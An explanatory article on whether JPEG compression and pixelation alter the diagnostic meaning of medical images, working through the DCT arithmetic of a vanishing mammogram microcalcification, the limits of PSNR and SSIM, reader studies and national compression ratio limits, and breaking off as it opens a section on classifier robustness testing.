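# Whether JPEG compression and pixelation can change the clinical meaning of medical images, and how to test for it

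## What JPEG compression and pixelation do to a medical image

JPEG compression stores an image in less space by discarding detail that the eye tends not to notice. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again causes pixelation, in which each block of pixels has a single value. Both are common in digital images, and in a medical image the lost detail may be the finding itself. Machine-learning researchers class both, along with blur and sensor noise, as corruptions, meaning changes to an image that nobody designed to fool a model.

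Hospitals have good reason to compress medical images, because the files can be very large. A tissue slide scanned at 40-fold magnification can measure 200,000 by 100,000 pixels, or more than 55 GB uncompressed, according to Høibø, Gaucher and colleagues' *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images* (2026). JPEG reduces that to about a tenth. Lossless compression, which restores every pixel exactly, normally reduces a file only to a half or a third of its size, according to the European Society of Radiology's position paper *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011).

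There are roughly three views on how JPEG compression and pixelation affect the clinical meaning of an image. Several radiological societies hold that compression within set limits leaves the diagnosis intact. Much work on testing image classifiers assumes that a corrupted image keeps its label, so any change in the model's prediction is an error. A third view is that corruption can remove the evidence for the label, in which case experts looking at the same image will disagree too. Judging between these views requires knowing what the two operations do to the pixels.

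### A cluster of calcium specks

A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, can show a cluster of tiny calcium deposits called microcalcifications. Most are harmless, but some mark an early cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to recommend a biopsy largely from their appearance and arrangement. *Association Between Microcalcification Patterns in Mammography and Breast Tumors* (Rizuana, Leong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of a group: at least five calcifications within 1 cm of each other, or a definable pattern.

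Much of the clinical meaning of calcium specks in a breast image comes from their shape. According to *Does establishing a preoperative nomogram including ultrasonographic findings help predict the likelihood*, BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting scheme for breast images, assigns a 10–50% chance of malignancy to amorphous specks (too small and hazy to have a clear outline) and 50–95% to fine linear or branching ones. Actual rates vary considerably with the patients studied. Fine pleomorphic specks, which vary in size and shape, predicted cancer 38.9% of the time in a study by Rizuana and colleagues and 80.2% in *Combined morphology and distribution features for risk stratification*, which used a sample enriched with biopsied lesions. Spacing also matters. *Evaluation of breast calcifications* describes a loose cluster (under 10 specks per square centimetre) as more likely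 benign and a compact one (over 20) as more likely malignant.

The clinical meaning of an image is the diagnosis or decision that a competent reader can support from it. For this mammogram to keep its meaning, the specks must remain visible and countable, a thin line of calcium must remain distinguishable from a smudge, and the gaps must stay roughly where they were. If one speck of five disappears, the remainder may no longer qualify as a group. These details are close to the image's resolution limit, because digital mammography detectors sample the breast at about 0.05 to 0.1 mm per pixel and the smallest specks cover a pixel or two.

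The case is deliberately hard. US rules bar lossy compression of digital mammograms for retention, transmission or final interpretation, as *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* notes.

### How JPEG works

ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published the JPEG standard in 1992. The version in everyday use takes the following steps.

The encoder first converts a colour image from red, green and blue values to one brightness channel and two colour channels. Because the eye resolves colour less finely than brightness, encoders usually store the colour channels at lower resolution. The Independent JPEG Group's free software halves their resolution in both directions by default, so that four pixels share one pair of colour values (Lane, 1998, *jcparam.c*). Stained tissue slides and photographs of moles go through this step, but mammograms don't because they contain only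 brightness values.

The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and treats every block on its own. It subtracts 128 from each value, so that 0–255 becomes −128 to 127, and applies the discrete cosine transform, or DCT. The transform rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each of which measures how much of a particular wave pattern the block contains. With f(x, y) for the shifted pixel values and u and v running from 0 to 7, the coefficient is

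F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 otherwise. The coefficient at u = v = 0 is proportional to the average brightness of the block. Higher u and v stand for finer ripples across and down. Nothing of substance is lost so far: the inverse transform returns the pixels, apart from small rounding effects in the computer's arithmetic.

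Next, the encoder divides each coefficient by the matching entry in an 8×8 quantisation table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, which loses information. The decoder later multiplies the rounded number by the same entry. If the entry is 60, a coefficient of 130 is stored as 2 and restored as 120, while a coefficient of 25 is stored as 0 and stays 0. Entries are mostly larger for fine ripples, so compression degrades those first. Finally, the encoder packs the rounded numbers, which are largely zeros, into a short code without further loss.

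The first row of the standard's example table for brightness is 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61, and the smallest entry in the whole table is 10. ITU derived the example tables from experiments on human vision and cautions that they are "not necessarily suitable for any particular application". Most software uses them anyway and offers one control, the JPEG quality or Q, from 1 to 100, which scales the whole table. Lane's code scales it by 5000/Q per cent when Q is below 50 and by 200 − 2Q per cent otherwise. Q 50 leaves the table unchanged, Q 75, the default, halves it, and Q 10 multiplies it by five, with entries capped at 255.

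This design causes two visible defects. JPEG rounds neighbouring blocks separately, so a smooth gradient can break into tiles with visible seams, which is called blocking. JPEG also builds a sharp edge from many fine ripples that cancel on either side of it. When some of them round to zero, the rest no longer cancel and leave faint echoes of the edge, called ringing. Clunie, Dennison and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, describe images losing fine detail first, then showing blocky or blotchy artefacts at higher compression.

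### A speck that vanishes

The arithmetic for a single speck is short enough to do in full. Suppose that one pixel of value 192 sits on a flat background of 128. After the subtraction the block holds 64 in one place and 0 in the other 63, so the double sum collapses to a single term:

F(u, v) = 16 · C(u) · C(v) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

When u and v are at least 1, neither cosine can exceed cos(π/16), or 0.981. Wherever the speck lies in the block, some coefficient has both cosines at that maximum in size, so the coefficient's size is 16 × 0.981² ≈ 15.4. The average-brightness coefficient is 16 × ½ = 8.

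At Q 10 the smallest step in the table is 5 × 10 = 50. A coefficient must reach half a step, 25, to round to anything other than zero. The largest one here is 15.4, so all 64 coefficients become zero, and the decoder returns a flat block of 128 with no trace of the speck. At Q 75, for a speck in the block's top-left corner, the largest coefficient is divided by a step of 6 and rounds to 3, so the speck survives somewhat distorted.

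Repeating the calculation for every entry in the table shows that, at Q 10, even a lone pixel of 250, almost white, disappears from any position in the block. Size helps a speck survive more than brightness does. A speck two pixels square, again at 192 and in the corner of a block, has a largest coefficient of about 52, which rounds to 1 when divided by the step of 60. The speck partly survives, but the average-brightness term still rounds to zero, so the block keeps a mean of 128 and darker ripples appear beside the bright patch. If the same speck is shifted one pixel horizontally and one vertically, so that it straddles the point where four blocks meet, each block receives a single bright pixel in its corner, and all four pixels vanish. Whether a small finding survives heavy JPEG compression can thus depend on where the block grid falls.

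Unlike the flat background in the example, a real mammogram has tissue texture and noise. These add to the coefficients and may push some above the threshold or keep others below it, so what happens to a real speck depends partly on chance. But the example does show that a setting readily available in software can completely delete a bright, isolated point.

### JPEG 2000

JPEG 2000, a later standard that many hospital archives also support, replaces the cosine transform with wavelets. The encoder splits the image into a half-size version and the detail needed to restore the full size, then repeats the split on each smaller version. It coarsens or drops detail coefficients from the finest levels first. According to the European Society of Radiology, the transform runs over the full image rather than over 8×8 squares, so no fixed grid shows through. *A Survey on Medical Image Compression*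 (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that wavelets produce fewer blocking artefacts. The typical damage is blur, which looks milder than blocking and can be harder to spot. The difference matters little for a one-pixel speck, because most of its energy is in the finest levels of detail, which the encoder reduces first.

JPEG 2000 also has a lossless mode and accepts any greyscale depth from 1 to 16 bits. It is not fully settled whether it preserves more than JPEG at the same file size. Høibø and colleagues found that, on patches of tissue, it made files 14% smaller than JPEG did while keeping a high similarity score, but Clunie and colleagues caution that it does not necessarily beat JPEG at equal size.

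### Why Q and compression ratio are not interchangeable

Studies of people reading images have mostly reported the compression ratio, which is the original file size divided by the compressed size, while software mostly has users set Q. There is no fixed conversion between the two, because Q sets how coarsely the encoder rounds, and the resulting ratio depends on what is in the picture. For example, *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) applied the same two settings to two sets of tissue images.

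| Image set | Original file | At Q 50 | At Q 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCSS (breast) | 545 KB | 154 KB, 3.5:1 | 57 KB, 10:1 |
| CRAG (colon) | 3,935 KB | 246 KB, 16:1 | 93 KB, 42:1 |

At Q 10, the ratio is about 10:1 for BCSS and 42:1 for CRAG. Much of this gap arises because the BCSS originals were already JPEG files at quality 75, while the CRAG originals were uncompressed. The higher ratio is therefore not good evidence that the colon images in CRAG were degraded far more.

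The image's content matters just as much. Høibø and colleagues report that a blank white patch of 512×512 pixels takes a little over 4 kB as a JPEG and 768 kB uncompressed, a ratio close to 190:1 with nothing lost. A slide that is mostly bare glass can therefore have a high overall ratio even though its tissue is only mildly compressed. Lane (1999), in *JPEG image compression FAQ*, says loss becomes visible at 10:1 to 20:1 for colour photographs and often around 5:1 for grey ones, because colour data start out three times as large and shrink more easily. A ratio of 10:1 therefore degrades a greyscale mammogram more than a colour photograph of skin.

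The compression ratio reported for a medical image depends on which bits are counted. A CT scanner typically sets aside 16 bits per pixel but uses 12. The European Society of Radiology recommends counting only the bits in use. Counting all 16 would raise a ratio of 10:1 to 13.3:1 for the same compressed image.

The same Q can also mean different things in different programs because, as Lane explains, the scale is arbitrary. Q 50 in Apple's 1990s software gave roughly the same result as Q 80 in the Independent JPEG Group's software, and Paint Shop Pro's scale ran backwards. Photoshop has used a scale with a maximum of 12, which *Mapping JPEG compression levels between Adobe Photoshop and GIMP 2.4* (2007) matches to about 98 in the free editor GIMP. JPEG 2000 has no equivalent of Q. According to *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*, its users instead specify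 a target PSNR, an error score defined below.

Even with the same encoder and Q, the size of the image changes how compression affects the anatomy. A block is always eight pixels wide, so at 0.07 mm per pixel it covers about 0.6 mm of breast. If the image is first shrunk fourfold, the block covers 2.2 mm, and the same rounding affects much larger structures. *Determining optimal medical image compression* argues that researchers should report Q, but it assumes that the software follows the Independent JPEG Group's scale. It is safer to report Q, the encoder, the image dimensions, the resulting ratio and any earlier compression, since Clunie and colleagues warn that a second round of lossy compression can degrade an image significantly.

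### Pixelation

Pixelation works directly on pixel values, without a transform. Software divides the image into squares, replaces each square with its average, and enlarges the result to the original size by repeating values. In the example of the lone speck, a 4×4 square holds fifteen pixels of 128 and one of 192, so its average is (15 × 128 + 192) / 16 = 132. Pixelation therefore turns the speck from a single pixel 64 grey levels above the background into a uniform 16-pixel square 4 levels above it.

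Pixelation leaves some trace of the bright pixel, unlike the JPEG example, but much of the detail is lost. The output would be identical if the bright pixel were in any of the other fifteen positions. Four bright pixels produce a flat square of 144 whether they form a row or a 2×2 clump. The row and the clump differ in the way a fine line of calcium differs from a smudge, and no reader or program can tell which was there from the square alone.

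Some programs shrink an image by keeping one pixel from each square instead of averaging them. The speck then has a one in sixteen chance of filling the whole square at full brightness, and otherwise it disappears.

Pixelation and blur both remove fine detail. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average centred on that pixel, so the values still change gradually from one pixel to the next and the peak of a blurred speck still marks where the speck was. Software can partly undo blur if the blur is known and the noise is low. Pixelation instead keeps a single number per square and creates straight edges at the borders of the squares. These edges have nothing to do with the patient, but a classifier may pick them up.

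Pixelation arises in ordinary use, such as when a doctor saves a thumbnail or takes a screenshot of a scan shown at reduced size and someone later enlarges it. It also arises when a pathologist magnifies a slide beyond the scanner's resolution. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022) gives this second case as its reason for testing pixelation, which it does at five severity levels. *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis* (2024) varies resolution for a similar reason, to mimic images that have been magnified or reduced.

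The most common and least visible cause of pixelation may be the resizing done before an image enters a classifier. Image classifiers usually accept a fixed, small input, often 224 pixels on a side. If software averages a mammogram 4,000 pixels tall down to 224 rows, each new pixel stands for roughly 320 old ones, and the example speck adds 64/320, or 0.2 of a grey level, which rounds to zero. Resizing has then removed the finding before any test of corruption begins. Designers can avoid this by feeding the model full-resolution patches.

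Some hospitals acquire CT scans as thin slices but archive only thick ones, which is like pixelation in the third dimension. The European Society of Radiology says this is arguably a much more severe reduction of data than lossy JPEG 2000 compression.

### Grey levels and windows

A display or an ordinary JPEG file has a bit depth of 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 shades of grey. Medical scanners often record 12 bits, or 4,096 shades. JPEG has a 12-bit variant, which the medical file standard DICOM supports, but cameras and web browsers use 8-bit versions only. Before saving a 12-bit scan as an 8-bit JPEG, software must merge shades, sixteen into one if it keeps the full range.

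Radiologists work around the screen's limited number of shades by windowing, which means choosing a range of stored values and stretching it from black to white. On CT, where stored values correspond to tissue density, a typical soft-tissue window covers 400 units, so each shade on the screen represents about 1.6 units instead of 16. Everything outside the window appears solid black or white. Radiologists can change the window at any time on the original scan, but an 8-bit JPEG exported with one window fixes that choice permanently. A lung finding saved in a bone window may be unrecoverable at any Q.

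In the worked example, a reader who narrows the window to the range from 120 to 136 will see the pixelated speck as a distinct pale square, because its 4-level difference from the background is now a quarter of the range from black to white. The same adjustment shows no speck in the JPEG version at Q 10, where the difference is exactly zero. On a real mammogram, noise would limit how much narrowing the window helps. A narrower window can also make compression damage obvious that was too faint to see in a wider one.

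### Why similarity scores miss the speck

Engineers usually grade compression with a number that compares the altered image with the original. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all pixels of the squared difference, and expresses it in decibels relative to the largest possible value, 255 for 8-bit images:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

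A higher PSNR means the compressed image is closer to the original. When the speck vanishes, one pixel is wrong by 64, a squared error of 4,096. Averaged over an image of 1,000×1,000 pixels, that is an MSE of 0.0041 and a PSNR of 72 dB. If all five specks of a minimal cluster vanish, the PSNR is still 65 dB. *Lossy Image Compression in a Preclinical Multimodal Imaging Study* cites values of 39 to 50 dB for one method of compressing abdominal MRI and CT images, and 70 to 75 dB for wavelet compression of brain MRI. On such a scale, a mammogram that is perfect except for its missing cluster would look excellent. Brightening every pixel by one grey level, which no reader would notice, gives an MSE of 1 and a PSNR of only 48 dB, so it scores worse than losing the whole cluster.

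The structural similarity index, SSIM, is closer to human vision. It slides a small window over both images and compares the local mean (μ), the local variance (σ²) and the covariance (σₓᵧ), which measures whether the two patches vary together:

SSIM = ((2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. With 8×8 windows, each window that contained the speck scores about 0.48, so SSIM detects the damage locally. But only 64 of about 986,000 window positions contained the speck, and researchers usually report the mean over all positions, which is 0.99997. With five separate specks, the mean is 0.9998.

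Averaging over the whole image causes this problem more than either formula does. PSNR is 72 dB over the whole image but only 30 dB over the speck's own 8×8 block. The European Society of Radiology likewise warns that a whole image may pass a test that a particular region fails, and recommends that any quality measure be computable for chosen regions and after windowing. Choosing the right region requires knowing in advance where the finding is, which is feasible for a test set with marked lesions but much less so for a hospital archive. Even a regional score measures only difference from the original, and further evidence is needed to determine how much difference is acceptable for diagnosis.

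### Labels, AUROC and the purpose of a safety evaluation

Testing whether a diagnosis is still the same after compression or pixelation requires knowing the original diagnosis, which medical datasets record with two kinds of label. An outcome label comes from evidence outside the image, such as a biopsy or what later happened to the patient. A reading label is the judgement of one or more experts who looked at the image. *Suspicious amorphous microcalcifications detected on full-field digital mammography* used both. Two breast radiologists described the calcifications, a third decided where they disagreed, and the researchers compared the descriptions with tissue examined under a microscope.

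The reading label and the outcome label can disagree even on pristine images. Rizuana and colleagues had biopsy results for 110 women with microcalcifications. Nine of the lesions were rated BI-RADS 5, the highest category of suspicion, and of those, eight were malignant and one was benign. Compression can also make the labels disagree. It cannot change the biopsy result, so the outcome label of a corrupted mammogram stays correct. But the reading label may change, because a radiologist who sees only the flat grey block has no specks to describe.

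For a classifier, a program that assigns a score or category to each image, the most common summary of performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Of the 110 biopsied lesions, 39 were malignant and 71 benign, so there are 2,769 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion. A model that ordered 2,215 of them correctly would have an AUROC of 0.80. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if compression lowers every score by the same amount, even though cancers that used to exceed the threshold for recall may now fall below it.

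A safety evaluation of a medical classifier is meant to find such failures before they affect patients. Clean images from the hospital that supplied the training data test the model's accuracy only under favourable conditions. The evaluation therefore also includes images likely to occur in use, such as compressed and resized files, and measures how often the model is wrong, in which direction, and whether it gives any warning. Lane cautioned in 1999 that errors invisible to the eye might still be a problem for machine analysis, so a radiologist's approval of the images is not enough to show that the classifier will read them correctly.

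A model can fail on a compressed image because of distribution shift or information loss. In distribution shift, the image still contains the detail the model needs, but it differs from the training images in a way that misleads the model. For example, the specks may still be visible, but the model misclassifies the seams between blocks because its training images had none. Training on compressed images may fix this. In information loss, the detail is gone, and training can't bring it back. If every pixel in a block is 128, no model can find a speck there, and one that still correctly reports cancer must be relying on something else in the image or be right by chance.

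## The view that compression within set limits leaves the diagnosis intact

The first argument for lossy compression is cost. HealthManagement (2012) described Canada's plan to keep every scan for the patient's lifetime in 18 large repositories. Canadian hospitals and clinics were performing about 45 million imaging exams a year, and the number was growing by 5% annually. Compressing the scans at 10:1 could save an estimated 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Storage prices had fallen by a factor of perhaps 200 in 15 years, but the volume of data had grown by the same factor. Large files are also slow to send, so a doctor at home or in a small clinic may wait a long while for a CT study of several hundred slices.

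Lossy compression saves far more space than lossless, reaching ratios of 20:1 or higher for some types of image, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Application of the Records management code of practice to radiology record retention* (2025). The college also describes two newer problems with large archives, which are the energy they use and the work of moving every record when a hospital changes supplier.

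Radiologists who defend lossy compression accept that it discards detail but hold that compression up to a known limit doesn't affect the diagnosis. They rely on reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a controlled set of images.

### Identical, indistinguishable, or equally good for diagnosis

"No loss" can mean three things. The strictest is that every pixel is identical, which only lossless compression achieves. A weaker meaning is that no difference is visible. Clunie and colleagues define this "visually lossless" compression by what a particular human observer can discern. The third meaning, and the one that matters to patients, is that readers make the same diagnoses as they would from the original. The European Society of Radiology recommends the term "diagnostically acceptable irreversible compression" for images that meet this standard.

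Meeting one of the two weaker standards doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A radiologist may notice that an image has become blocky and still find the fracture, and the society reports evidence of this for some body parts and tasks. The society cautions that researchers have done less to test whether compression with no visible effect also preserves the diagnosis, although this inference looks safer because a change nobody can see can hardly mislead a radiologist. Even if an experiment finds no visible difference, radiologists may still perform worse on hard tasks, such as detecting a faint lesion or judging fine texture. The result also applies only to the window settings that the experimenter chose.

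### What physicians noticed

Alexander Flint measured both visible change and perceived harm in *Determining optimal medical image compression* (2012). He took 40 greyscale images from CT, MRI and X-ray and saved each at every JPEG quality from Q 100 down to Q 1. Eight physicians scrolled through the versions and marked the quality at which distortion became clinically meaningful. Their 320 answers averaged Q 23.1 ± 7.0. The physicians differed noticeably, but none put the point above Q 44 for any image.

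Flint also showed ten physicians pairs of images, one at Q 100 and one at a lower quality. They flipped between the two and picked the one that looked worse, guessing if they had to. Between Q 50 and Q 95, they couldn't reliably identify the lower-quality image. They beat chance at Q 35 and Q 20, but reached high accuracy only at Q 5. Flint concluded that Q 50 or higher, a compression ratio of roughly 15:1 or less for his images, is generally safe.

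Flint's study is decent evidence about what physicians notice but much weaker evidence about diagnosis. Flint acknowledges that he did not test whether readers could distinguish disease from normal anatomy. A physician who scrolls down from Q 100 has already seen the finding and only has to judge whether it still looks right, which is easier than finding it in an image that arrives compressed. Flint also co-founded a company that makes software for sharing medical images, so he had a commercial interest in the answer.

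The paired test was also small. If each physician judged eight images at all seven qualities, there were 80 comparisons at each quality, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Physicians who picked out the compressed image 60% of the time could have been indistinguishable from physicians who were guessing. Readers in other settings have been more sensitive to compression. In a 2007 experiment with abdominal CT, six readers could distinguish images compressed at 10:1 from the originals at least 95% of the time, though they almost never could at 5:1.

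Another reason for caution about Q 50 is that it can erase a faint one-pixel speck. At that setting the smallest step in the standard quantization table is 10, so any coefficient below 5 rounds to zero. A single pixel 20 grey levels above a flat background has no coefficient larger than 15.4 × 20/64 = 4.8, so Q 50 erases it wherever it lies in the block. A physician flipping between two whole images would notice the loss only if they were looking at exactly that spot.

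### Mammograms at 20:1 and 40:1

Destounis, Somerville and colleagues (2010), in *Perceived Sufficiency of Full-Field Digital Mammograms With and Without Irreversible Image Data*, tested compression on mammograms, a hard case. Fifteen radiologists viewed 100 digital mammograms, 50 of them showing proven cancers, as pairs on two monitors. The pairs compared lossless images with 20:1 compression, lossless with 40:1, and 20:1 with 40:1. The compression was a wavelet method from Fujifilm, so the results don't transfer directly to ordinary JPEG.

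The radiologists judged whether each image's quality was good enough for comparison with the next year's mammogram. In the pairs of lossless and 20:1 images, they accepted 97.37% of each type. In the pairs with 40:1 images, they accepted 97.67% of each type. They correctly named the less compressed image in 16–18% of pairs. Guessing between the two images would give 50%, so they presumably often reported no difference.

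The question suits the product's purpose, which was to keep small copies of old mammograms at hand while the lossless originals went into the archive. The answers do not show that a radiologist would find a cancer in the compressed version, and Destounis and colleagues say that they did not study diagnostic accuracy. Because both versions were on view, a reader who recognised a lesion in one would know where to look in the other. Readers also could not adjust the window settings. Where they identified an area of interest, they rated its appearance in the 40:1 version as equal to or better than in the lossless one in about 90% of pairs, and worse in nearly 10%.

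Two earlier experiments described by Destounis and colleagues did test detection, with conflicting results. Suryanarayanan and colleagues used simulated masses and calcification clusters on 100 digital mammograms and found that JPEG 2000 compression above 15:1 affected detection of microcalcifications. Penedo and colleagues used 112 mammograms and found no drop in detection of clusters or masses even at 80:1. Each experiment had five readers. One possible reason for the conflict is that Penedo's images were scans of film. If a scanner samples film more finely than its detail warrants, heavy compression can remove a lot of data but little anatomical detail. Suryanarayanan's result is more relevant to today's digital mammograms, although simulated lesions may behave differently from real ones.

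### The pan-Canadian study

The largest study, *Pan-Canadian Evaluation of Irreversible Compression Ratios* (Koff, Bak and colleagues, 2009), tested diagnosis directly. It compared JPEG and JPEG 2000 across five imaging methods and seven areas of the body to give the Canadian Association of Radiologists a basis for national limits. The team collected more than 2,500 exams and enrolled over 100 radiologists, with at least five in each of 23 reading sessions.

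AuntMinnie's *Canadian research finds no loss with lossy compression* (2007) describes the procedure. Each radiologist received 70 images or short stacks of CT slices, four abnormal for every normal one, and viewed them on their everyday workstation. They chose a diagnosis from a short list, marked where they saw the problem and rated their confidence. Compression ratios ran from 20:1 to 30:1 for X-rays, 10:1 to 15:1 for CT and 16:1 to 24:1 for MRI. In a separate task, the radiologists compared compressed images with their originals. They saw no difference in more than 89% of comparisons and no loss of diagnostic information in another 8%.

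With results nearly complete, 18 of 21 combinations of body area and imaging method showed no differences. Most of the exceptions were differences between JPEG and JPEG 2000. For bone X-rays compressed at 30:1, sensitivity (the share of abnormal images that readers correctly identified) was 0.97 with JPEG and 0.85 with JPEG 2000. For body CT, the averages were 0.95 and 0.91.

Critics asked whether the study was large enough to detect a loss. Norman, Bak and Matos (2010), in a *Letter to the Editor*, answered by pooling all the body areas. The average effect of compression on sensitivity was close to zero, with individual values from −1.4% to +1.7%. The pooled data gave a 99% chance of detecting a 3.5% difference in sensitivity, but only about a 50% chance for a 1% difference. This is the best single piece of evidence for radiologists' view, and it makes a large average loss within the tested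 range very unlikely.

Their explanation for the scattered exceptions is less convincing. Eight of 42 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Norman and colleagues correctly replied that at least one such result was almost certain to arise by chance, but chance alone would produce only about two. If the comparisons were independent, eight or more would occur by chance in roughly one study in 1,000. They were not fully independent, so this figure is only a guide, but something besides chance probably contributed to the differences between the groups. Compression damage may not have been the cause, since readers of bone X-rays did better at three of the compressed settings than with the originals. No reader saw the same image at two settings, so some settings may have had easier images.

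The averages also don't show how few images each reader saw at any one setting. The seven settings were the original and two formats at three ratios each. If the 70 images were spread evenly, a reader saw about eight abnormal images and two normal ones at each setting. One missed finding would lower that reader's sensitivity at that setting by 12.5 percentage points.

The Canadian group later repeated the exercise with thin-slice CT, which is noisier and harder to compress, and chose subtle abnormalities. Twenty-five radiologists read images compressed at 6:1, 9:1 and 12:1. Sensitivity was 0.70 for uncompressed images, 0.60 for JPEG and 0.62 for JPEG 2000. The differences were not statistically significant, and the group concluded that compression had no effect on accuracy. But a real drop of eight to ten points would matter a great deal, and the study couldn't rule one out. The European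 Society of Radiology warns against this mistake of treating a failure to detect a difference as proof that there is none. Ridley (2009), in *Perceptual differences seen with 3D JPEG 2000 compression*, reports that another team advised against compressing thin slices at 8:1 or higher without considering possible effects on diagnosis.

### The published limits

The European Society of Radiology endorsed the ratios of three national bodies instead of setting its own: the Royal College of Radiologists in the UK (2008), the Canadian Association of Radiologists (2008) and the German Röntgen Society (2009). The table gives the maximum ratios the society collected for some common types of image.

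| Type of image | UK | Canada, JPEG | Canada, JPEG 2000 | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10:1 | 30:1 | 30:1 | 10:1 |
| Bone X-ray | 10:1 | 30:1 | 20:1 | 10:1 |
| Mammogram | 20:1 | 25:1 | 25:1 | 15:1 |
| CT, head | 5:1 | 12:1 | 8:1 | 5:1 |
| CT, chest or bone | 5:1 | 15:1 | 15:1 | 8:1 |
| MRI | 5:1 | 24:1 | 24:1 | 7:1 |

All three bodies allow more compression for X-rays than for CT of the head, but their limits differ widely. Canada's limit for MRI is almost five times the UK's. According to HealthManagement, the Canadian standard also expects radiologists to make their diagnosis from the compressed image, which becomes the legal record, and does not require hospitals to keep the original. Without the original, nobody could check later whether compression had hidden something.

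The German figures came from a conference of more than 80 experts, who considered the 56 highest-scoring studies from 216 publications. The German Commission on Radiological Protection adopted the figures in *Data compression of X-ray images* (2011) as a way to satisfy German law, which permits compression for archiving if the image keeps its "diagnostic validity". The commission counted only studies that measured diagnosis. It says it still kept the ratios low because those studies mostly used everyday cases, so they can't show that every small change is harmless.

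Mammograms have higher compression limits than CT despite their tiny specks, probably partly because much of a mammogram is empty background, which raises the ratio just as bare glass does on a tissue slide. The European Society of Radiology notes that the size of the breast on a fixed detector strongly affects how much an image can be compressed. At 20:1, an image of a small breast may therefore lose little detail and one of a large breast considerably more, although both comply with the UK limit. The society considers PSNR, despite its faults, a better measure of quality than the compression ratio.

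The United States has taken a different approach. HealthManagement reported in 2012 that, for images other than mammograms, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only that the compression method and ratio be stated, and the American College of Radiology left the choice to a qualified physician. The country bans lossy mammograms, but radiologists may consult lossy copies of earlier ones for comparison, according to *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*. Germany's commission set no ratio for screening mammograms because of existing legal restrictions, though it thought the evidence would have supported one.

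It is unclear how many of these limits still apply in 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists wrote in March 2025 that many of the published guidelines, including its own, have not been updated or have been withdrawn, and that their recommendations are inconsistent. The German commission wanted its ratios reviewed within five years, by 2016. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging* (2022) is due for review by 2027. The description of the US mammography ban dates from 2016. It is safest to treat the ratios in the table as what expert panels accepted around 2010, and to check national rules before relying on the ratios.

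A lot of compression now happens in settings that no panel's limits cover, such as when someone forwards a scan through a messaging app. Evidence that 10:1 compression is safe under supervision does not apply there. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidelines for Image Viewing and Reporting Systems, Diagnostic Displays* (2026), a consultation draft from June, warns that phones frequently apply lossy compression to images viewed outside proper medical software. It also strongly advises against clinical review over video calls, which always compress the picture.

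### The defenders' reply, and what would settle the matter

Defenders of compression address the worry about small findings by setting a separate, low limit for each part of the body. Diagnostic Imaging reported on an early Canadian literature review that rejected a single ratio for all images and accepted 50:1 for large images such as X-rays and 40:1 for MRI. The eventual Canadian limits were well below both. AuntMinnie's *Canadian radiologists pursue lossy compression research* quotes the plan to follow "the most conservative majority opinion" of the readers. JPEG 2000 did worse on bone X-rays at 25:1 and 30:1, so its limit there is 20:1. Its limit for CT of the head is 8:1, lower than any CT ratio in the original trial.

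Defenders can also point out that radiologists already accept larger changes to images. According to the German commission's summary, the 2008 UK guidance held that the choice of reconstruction kernel, the filter that makes a CT image sharper or smoother, probably affects later processing of the image more than lossy compression does. Without compression, a scan may also arrive too late, or the hospital may have deleted it.

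These are good arguments for compression as a policy, but they don't show how much safety margin the limits contain. Canada's limits for chest X-rays, chest CT and MRI equal the highest ratios that the original trial tested. The trial found no point of failure for those images, so that point could be just above the limit or far beyond it. The UK and German limits leave more room, but they are also based mainly on mixed, everyday cases.

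The evidence is weakest for rare findings. If a study includes 50 cancers and compression hides none of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% requires about 300 cancers, with none hidden. Each kind of finding needs its own sample of that size, because results for large masses can't establish whether compression hides specks of calcium.

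The limits were also written for human readers. Katzis, Berbakov and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications*, note that the Canadian standard doesn't cover computer-aided diagnosis. The European Society of Radiology said in 2011 that data on such software were limited, but that early results suggested compression had a significant influence on it. The German commission cites studies in which programs that find and measure lung nodules tolerated 48:1 compression, but calls the results controversial. Researchers therefore have to test separately how much compression a classifier tolerates.

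A reader study would settle most of the dispute if it used only hard cases that compression is likely to damage, such as faint microcalcifications with biopsy results. The European Society of Radiology calls this a stress set. Radiologists would search each mammogram for lesions without knowing whether it was compressed and without seeing the original beside it. They would read every case twice, once as the original and once compressed to the published limit, with enough time between readings to forget it. Some readers should be inexperienced, because the society warns that compression with a negligible average effect could still cause them to miss a difficult finding. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a drop in detection they would accept. With several hundred small cancers, a result within that margin would support the limits for the findings that compression is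 most likely to obscure, while a clearly larger drop would mean that the published compression ratios for mammography are too high.

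## The view that a corrupted image keeps its label and the model is at fault

Engineers who test image classifiers seldom involve a clinician. They corrupt copies of labelled images with software and count how often the classifier's answer differs from the original label. They assume that the object in the picture has not changed, so the original label is still correct and every new error is the model's fault.

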